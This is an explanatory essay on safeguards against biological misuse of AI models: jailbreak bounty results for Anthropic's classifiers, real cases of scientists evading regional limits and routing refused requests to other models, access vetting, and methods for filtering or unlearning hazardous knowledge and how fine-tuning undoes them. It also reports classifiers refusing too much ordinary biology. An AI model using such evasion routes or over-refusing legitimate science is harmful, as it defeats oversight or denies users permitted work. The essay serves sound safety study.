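Anthropic calls its real-time classifiers Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules behind them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trains them. The constitution lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content to block and to allow. A published example on chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as prohibited. Anthropic's scheme for Claude Opus 4 also had a borderline category.

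The permitted and borderline categories matter as much as the prohibited one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier trained from a similar constitution, points out that a subject such as cyber abuse includes both attacks and defence against them. A label for the whole subject doesn't show a classifier which uses are prohibited, so the rules also have to name the legitimate ones, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

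A helpful-only model then writes questions for every category, with harmful and harmless replies to each, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks. A helpful-only model also invents new attacks. Engineers add harmless conversations to reduce false alarms, then fine-tune a language model on all the labelled examples.

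The output classifier has the harder job because it must judge a reply that isn't finished. Let *p*ₜ be its estimate, after the first *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete reply is harmful. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. For a reply of *T* tokens, the main part of the training loss is

loss = −Σ [*y* ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

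Training reduces the loss by pushing every *p*ₜ towards the label, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful reply from its opening words. In use, software stops the reply the first time *p*ₜ goes above the threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.8 and the first three scores were 0.05, 0.30 and 0.85, the reply would end at the third token. A lower threshold would stop harmful replies sooner but interrupt more harmless ones.

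Since the rules are in plain language, a company can revise them and retrain the classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes how Anthropic did this for Fable 5 over several weeks, with expert advice, because the model was blocking too much ordinary biology. The new classifier still blocked some low-risk questions to leave a safety margin.

### What did thousands of hours of attacks show?

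To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to find a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten CBRN questions, which the team chose so that the questions themselves were not hazardous. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and the central estimate was 4,720 hours.

A grading program compared the answers in participants' reports with those of a helpful-only model. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half as much detail. When the graders required similar detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but a fault in the software around the classifiers had caused the result.

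This prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons, using a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it with automated attacks, including techniques not used in its training. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

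The practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. This version was usable, but the 2025 paper's evidence for it comes from automated attacks and is weaker than the evidence from human attackers, who tested a system that was unusable.

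Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the participants' own prompts. A helpful-only model gave harmful detail in about 16 per cent of cases and a model with refusal training in about 14 per cent, so refusal training made little difference against people who had set out to get round it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Even the helpful-only model's rate was low because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and the changed question no longer drew the dangerous answer.

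In a later public challenge, Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four passed all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. HackerOne, which hosted the challenge, gives 339 as the number of participants in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, so it is unclear how many people failed at the first question. It also reports that one of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks.

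Thirty-three hours is a small obstacle for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. But the graders told contestants when an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have. The contestants' answers were also worse than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, and their scores were about 30 per cent lower overall. Some of that gap is because contestants moved on as soon as they had passed.

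Anthropic cautions that these classifiers predate the ones it deployed with Claude Opus 4. The newer classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. In automated tests before the release, they blocked 98.3 per cent of effective attacks collected from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how well the newer classifiers would stop new attacks designed to beat them.

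Anthropic's case for safety also depends on repairing weaknesses quickly. In one test, its engineers had a model write variations on older jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deployment could take days. The new classifier also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

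With repairs at this speed, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs advice throughout a long project would often find that the jailbreak had stopped working, but they could save up their questions for a day when one worked. Anthropic acknowledges that it has less assurance against attackers who need only a little help.

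### The 2026 successor

The older output classifier judged a reply without seeing the question, so it could miss disguised answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. It was more robust but cost 50 per cent more to run, so they added a cheaper check that passes only suspicious exchanges to it.

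In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't stop a harmless answer. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores. OpenAI also uses two steps, but its first classifier only checks whether the conversation is about biology.

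Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts by red teamers | Computing cost, with the oldest at 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
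| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The refusal rate comes from a trial run in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results fill the main gap in the 2025 evidence, because the system that red teamers attacked also needed little compute and rarely refused anyone.

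The flaw counts are small, though. At the oldest system's rate, red teamers would have found about four flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one may be partly luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the fact that paid contestants found none is weak evidence that none exists. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, although the British and American government institutes also attacked versions of the system.

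### Ninety-five true flags in ten thousand

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. The number of flags is

100 × 0.95 + 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 95 + 10,000

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to read them all, and would not see the five harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

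A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much other evidence it has. Stopping a reply by mistake annoys the user, but a company that banned or reported every user after a single flag would be wrong in about 99 per cent of cases. The same reasoning applies to the successor system. If it refuses 0.05 per cent of 10 million exchanges and only 100 exchanges are harmful, at least 4,900 of its 5,000 refusals are mistakes.

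A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones remain, which a small team can read. Two similar classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which may explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

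Reviewers can also look for patterns across an account. If false alarms were independent, an innocent user with 100 conversations would have about a 0.015 per cent chance of getting three or more flags. An attacker who disguised requests so well that the classifier caught only a fifth of them would still have about a 96 per cent chance of getting three or more flags in 30 conversations. But false alarms aren't independent. A virologist asks similar questions every day, so legitimate specialists accumulate flags.

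### What share of the traffic does the company check?

A classifier can only stop conversations it runs on. If it runs on 80 per cent of harmful conversations and detects 95 per cent of those, overall detection is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. Detection is zero for someone who has found a route the classifier doesn't cover. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms were such a route for eleven months.

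Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who looked for such routes. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

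Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, so no copies of conversations remained for later review. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, and used Claude to write much of the code. The research continued even though Anthropic's classifiers had protected Claude.

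In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic thinks these models gave mostly clerical help. If a company can't guard every model equally, its weakest models should have the lightest safeguards, as long as it has judged their abilities correctly.

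Zero data retention is harder to justify for a strong model. A classifier can still block a reply as the model writes it, but nobody can search old conversations for patterns. Anthropic says that identifying misuse in this field requires retaining some data. Yet according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use that model with zero data retention until the company offers a way to store the data in the customer's own cloud. Hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want zero retention, but Anthropic then has to rely more on knowing who those customers are.

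### When the text doesn't settle it

In the other three cases Anthropic describes, the classifiers let most of the work through. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The stated plan was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. One told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

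The classifiers were working as Anthropic intended. It had designed them to keep known weapons out of the hands of novices, and the people in all five cases were working scientists studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects them but also prevents outsiders from checking its suspicions. The scientists or their suppliers had evaded its regional restrictions, but a scientist with no lawful way to use Claude might do that for innocent reasons.

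Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that no filter can settle such cases from the text alone. An impostor can type whatever a real scientist would, but would find it harder to fake a government certificate. He proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a credential to each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open, the middle category requires proof of identity and the highest requires a biosafety certificate. This would add the check on entitlement (*φ* in Li and colleagues' notation) that an ordinary model lacks.

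If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. Restricting answers that are now open to everyone is a harder choice. It would hinder attackers who break a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, but also inconvenience everyone else. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than two dollars per user.

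His proposal is untested, and he acknowledges two serious drawbacks. It links people's real names to their questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

In the September cases, at least some of the researchers had real posts at real institutions, so an identity check would have confirmed who they were but not what their work was for. They might not have known themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A company therefore has to judge the institution as well as the applicant. That is partly a political decision, and it may exclude honest scientists because of what their governments do.

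### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it let some customers use models without the real-time classifiers if their work required it. Staff checked that each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. Small research groups can sometimes qualify too. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* says that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions.

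Anthropic has set up a biology access programme with the US government for its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 it expected to open enrolment soon. At the time, Fable 5 handed much of professional biologists' work to a weaker model, and the programme meant to solve this had not begun.

OpenAI has published more of its terms. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person to oversee the programme. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund.

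Those terms cover OpenAI's general models. The company has a separate approval process for access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that approval covers particular users within an approved organisation, so buying a subscription isn't enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names some of those with access, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA. These groups would lose a useful tool if OpenAI blocked the subject for everyone.

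Much of this vetting relies on the customer. OpenAI asks an organisation to declare that it has insider controls, but the published terms include no mention of OpenAI inspecting them. The customer also has to control access among its own staff, which Anthropic found difficult with its contractors. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a lighter arrangement for an ordinary subscription plan: Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add colleagues. That is fine for a subscription, but if an exemption worked the same way, the developer might know little about most of the people using the exemption.

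### The risk from exempted accounts

An attacker who gets into an exempted account doesn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic considers whether an attacker could get in by passing the vetting or by stealing the key that an approved customer's software uses to reach the model. It thinks both are unlikely because it monitors these customers, requires them to meet security standards and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

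Criminals do steal such keys, however. Anthropic describes hackers who took AI keys from software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. There is no sign that the key had a biology exemption, but the case shows that a thief can use the key of a properly approved customer. A rule that customers must report misuse within 24 hours helps little until they notice it.

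The risk grows with the number of exemptions. If each approved organisation had an independent 0.5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its account in a year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 10 per cent with 20 organisations and 92 per cent with 500. A programme that is safe as a small pilot may therefore not stay safe when thousands of laboratories join.

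A developer can reduce the damage an exemption from the classifier might do by limiting it to the subjects the laboratory works on and giving it an end date. It can also keep the classifier running with blocking turned off, so staff still have a record to review. A laboratory approved for vaccine research that suddenly asked about an unrelated toxin would then attract attention.

### Checking permission before a file reaches the model

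A company can apply the same principle to its own documents more reliably than to its customers' questions. The intelligence analyst's document library works this way, and so could the internal assistant that might reveal a confidential ranking of weapons scenarios. The software would identify the employee from their login and search only the files that person may open. An employee without access to the ranking could not get it by rewording a question, because the model would never have received it.

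This check avoids the base-rate problem because the software looks up a name on a list instead of estimating anyone's intent. It can still go wrong if a file is mislabeled or an employee changes teams and keeps their old permissions.

The system should check the employee's permissions before the model sees any files. If the assistant instead searches with its own account, which can open everything, the company is again relying on an instruction telling the model to leave out whatever the employee shouldn't see. A summary of a restricted file can reveal as much as the file, so the summary and any saved conversation that quotes the file should carry the same restrictions. If the assistant writes notes for ten people, it should use only files that all ten may read.

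Permissions also have to apply to any agents that an assistant starts. Each new agent should be able to open only files that the employee could open and the task requires, and the software should check again for every file.

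## Can the knowledge be removed or locked away instead?

Permission checks can protect a file, but not virology knowledge already stored in a model's weights. Developers who want to change the weights have three options. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject, use unlearning to suppress the subject in a finished model, or confine the subject during training to a part of the model that they can later delete.

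### How much did Anthropic's filter remove?

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of their filter by training pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text. For the other, the team replaced the documents that the classifier had scored as most likely to be harmful, keeping the total number of documents the same. They then tested both models on WMDP's proxy questions, which each have four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

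Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. That is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Out of 100 questions, the ordinary model got roughly nine more right than guessing would give, and the filtered model got about six more.

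The 33 per cent figure is the better measure of the filter's effect, but it is less precise than it looks. Each accuracy score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25 or as high as 41 per cent.

The ordinary model also had little of this knowledge to begin with. Assuming both models guessed whenever they lacked the answer, the ordinary model could answer about 12 per cent of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show how much knowledge a similar filter would remove from a model that outscores most virologists.

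Chen and colleagues found that the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the results for mathematics were noisier. Chemistry and biology were most at risk, because a stricter filter would start to remove legitimate science.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could put the missing knowledge back, which Chen and colleagues did not do. It also used larger models and a blunter filter. The researchers, from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models.

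Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on biology close to the hazardous kind. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this stage without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier could check the rest and flag documents for removal. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

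The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent of the documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped questions that models could answer without reading them and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

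The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology papers the filter was meant to remove. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single 10,000-step attack would cost only about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the text would be harder to get, because even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to make and a hazardous collection would need rarer expertise.

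That argument is stronger for an expert's unpublished notes than for what a filter usually removes. The removed documents came from a public collection of web pages, so an attacker could look for them there. The attacker would still have to sort the useful documents from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection of removed documents as a precaution.

### Removing words instead of documents

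A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, even if only one sentence is hazardous. If the filter keeps the page, a model can learn from that sentence. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens in the training data. Its classifier looks at the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may be about medicine or computer security. In one version of the method, the model can read a flagged token but doesn't learn to predict it. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

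The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, which are too small for useful tests of weapons knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the models should still know.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown in computing:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well

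For the largest model tested, the stricter version gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an ordinary model would have predicted medical text just as well after using about a seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that developers worry about are far larger.

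The models filtered by token scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their free-form answers to medical questions were sometimes fluent nonsense.

The 7,000-fold figure for computing describes how little medicine the model learned from its general training. An attacker could restore the knowledge with less computing than that by fine-tuning the model directly on medical text. The filtering method also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling mistakes, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but the models then became worse at everything.

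### Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model from scratch. Unlearning takes much less computation because it alters a finished model. In a common method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), engineers train the model so that hazardous text produces random patterns in its internal calculations, while its response to other text stays the same. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject.

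A small change to a model's weights can make it answer badly without removing what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities underneath. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach an unlearned model the subject again, because a short period of training can remove the wrapper and make the old knowledge usable.

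In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. It worked well until they fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens, which reversed most of the effect.

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues applied an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The biology knowledge quickly returned, although the articles had not been chosen to teach it. The filtered models learned nothing hazardous from the same articles, since they had no hidden knowledge to recover. A company that keeps training a model after unlearning could therefore undo its own safeguard by accident.

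Unlearning is still useful when the company keeps the weights private, because customers can't retrain a model they can only query. But the company would have to retest the model after every later round of training and be careful about offering customers a fine-tuning service.

### Confining a subject to part of the model

Filtering works badly if the classifier misses documents, because the model learns from whatever gets through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method meant to make such mistakes matter less. The model still trains on the unwanted text, but the method controls which weights that text can change.

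During normal training, software calculates how to adjust every weight so that the model would predict the latest text better. These adjustments are based on numbers called gradients. Shilov and colleagues divide the weights, *θ*, into a small group reserved for the unwanted subject and a large group for everything else. Training then depends on how the classifier has labelled the text:

- If the text is about the unwanted subject, the software sets the large group's gradients to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from it.
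- If the text is clearly about something else, the software switches off the reserved weights, so the model learns to manage without them.
- If the label is uncertain, all the weights learn in the usual way.

When training ends, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what those weights have learned.

Most of what the model learned about the unwanted subject from the uncertain text ended up in the reserved weights, even though that text can affect the whole model. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mainly changed them instead of the others. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but after deletion the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained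 on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the amount missed.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It ended up with less knowledge of biology, but more of medicine, chemistry and the environment, than a model trained without articles on any of those four subjects. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

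### One model for users with different permissions

A method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the research company AE Studio, developed it with Anthropic.

Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules. When the model trains on virology papers, both the core and the virology module help predict the text. The module always learns from the papers, but the core learns from them only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without one.

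For each layer, the output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ module₂(*h*) + …

Here *h* is what the layer receives, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. A company could set these values from a user's permissions. A vetted vaccine laboratory would get *m* = 1 for virology and 0 for nuclear physics, while members of the public would get 0 for both. The switches would serve as the missing policy function *φ*, but they could only allow or block whole subjects.

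Roland and colleagues tested GRAM in a model with 800 million weights, using four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as leaving the data out of training, and performance on general text remained close to that of an ordinary model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of the four modules kept or deleted. A company that filtered the training data instead would have to train 16 models.

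A model can still predict some text on a topic after that topic has been deleted. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model with a topic deleted by GRAM predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 61 per cent of its training. The figure for a filtered model was 65 per cent, so GRAM removed slightly more. Much of the remaining ability was probably general skill with language, which helps a model predict any story.

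GRAM was also much better than filtering when labels were missing. When only half of the training data in the four-subject test was labelled, the same measure was 60 per cent for GRAM and 85 per cent for filtering. The modules absorbed some of the unlabelled text, much as the reserved weights had absorbed the unlabelled Spanish.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, which did nearly as well. They trained a model on general text only, froze its weights and added a small set of extra weights for each subject. This worked for one subject at a time, but performance generally got worse when they switched on several sets together. GRAM's modules could be combined without that loss, which matters for a laboratory that needs a model with knowledge of both virology and cybersecurity.

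Switching off a module gives less protection than deleting it. Someone who stole the complete weights would get every module, so the developer would have to guard them as closely as any other model's. A wrong setting could also switch on the virology module for people who shouldn't have it. Before releasing an open-weight version, the developer would need to delete the hazardous modules.

The permissions are also broad, because a laboratory with access to the virology module could ask about anything in it. The company would therefore still need classifiers and logs for those users.

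### How much retraining undoes each method?

Researchers usually compare these methods by measuring how much text an attacker needs to bring a model back to the level of an ordinary one. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did it for medicine in *DETER*, where they also added a method of their own. They removed medical documents from the training data, as a filter would, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

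| Method | Biology text needed, in tokens (Shilov and colleagues; 254 million weights) | Medical text needed, in tokens (Glarou and Jaggi; about 1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on a model already filtered |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million | Not tested |
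| Filtering and suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Within each column, the best methods take at least several times as much retraining to undo as unlearning does. Glarou and Jaggi's method took about 20 times as much medical text to undo as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. It caused little loss in general ability but made the model somewhat worse at biology.

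The two columns give very different figures for document filtering, which took at least 85 million tokens to undo in one test and 100,000 in the other. The tests set different targets. Shilov and colleagues asked when the filtered model would match one that had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and tested it on more of those articles. Glarou and Jaggi's target was an ordinary model's score on medical research papers, but that model had learned mainly from educational web pages. A filtered model might reach this target quickly just by getting used to how research papers are written, without learning much medicine. A company can therefore use these figures to rank methods within a test, but not to predict how long its own safeguard would hold.

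### What if someone supplies the missing text?

A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it from a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. Filtering may offer little protection if a model can search the web or an attacker can paste in a paper. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

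O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. This is true of a single fact in a clear passage, but less convincing for a long project, because models can explain difficult papers and combine information from several of them. Novices with models also did far better than novices with the internet alone.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's use of hazardous text even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best results across the attacks. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage, every combination of defences failed.

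This weakness is less serious for a company that keeps its weights private. An attacker would have to send the hazardous text through the company's classifiers, which gives them more to detect than a short question would. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to work through the subject step by step in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

### Could a model work out what is missing?

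A capable model might also reconstruct hazardous knowledge from the ordinary science it still has. So far, though, filtering and GRAM have both become more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion weights in Roland and colleagues' tests. Nobody has run such tests on a model that can reason like today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

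The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained are another reason for caution about filtering. Filtering out viral data lowered the largest model's score for ranking mutations by 0.34 for retroviruses, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. For some viruses, then, the model could do about as well by learning from other proteins.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method can cleanly remove an ability that overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep. Virology for weapons overlaps in this way with virology for vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering therefore suits a developer willing to give up most of virology, but not one that wants to remove only the dangerous part.

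### What happens to defensive researchers?

Removing most of a model's knowledge of virology would hurt people who work on vaccines and outbreaks, because they would lose a useful assistant. If the model gave fluent but false answers instead of refusing, they might not notice at first. Those answers would also mislead an attacker.

A company could give vetted researchers a more knowledgeable version of its model. The cheapest way would be to connect the filtered model to a library of sensitive papers that only approved users can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this approach, which would turn the model's ability to use supplied text into an advantage. The company could also train a separate copy on the missing subject, which Rathi and Radford expect to be fairly efficient for a developer. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning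 than from its original training, which is a reason to prefer a removable module that learns the subject during original training.

Another worry is that a model without knowledge of a danger won't recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering may therefore work well alongside refusal training. However, the filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling one medical field from another, so a developer might struggle to make them refuse some medical questions and answer the rest.

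### Which methods are in use?

Of the three approaches, filtering has the clearest record of use in released models. OpenAI states that it removed some harmful CBRN data before training gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) confirms that classifiers screened that model's training data for CBRN material. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, and Evo 2's developers left out some viruses.

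Other statements are vaguer. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the training data for its open-weight models, but only in a passage about reducing harmful content in general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for particular harms to future training. A developer can therefore truthfully call its training data filtered even if it removed nothing about weapons.

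Even the clearer statements are hard to assess. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss shows that the company used a filter, but not how much the filter reduced the models' knowledge.

The results for unlearning, token filtering, suppression during training and Selective Gradient Masking all come from experiments. Chen and colleagues do not claim that any released version of Claude used their filter. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has yet tested GRAM on a model as large as the leading ones, or checked whether its modules stay separate after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.
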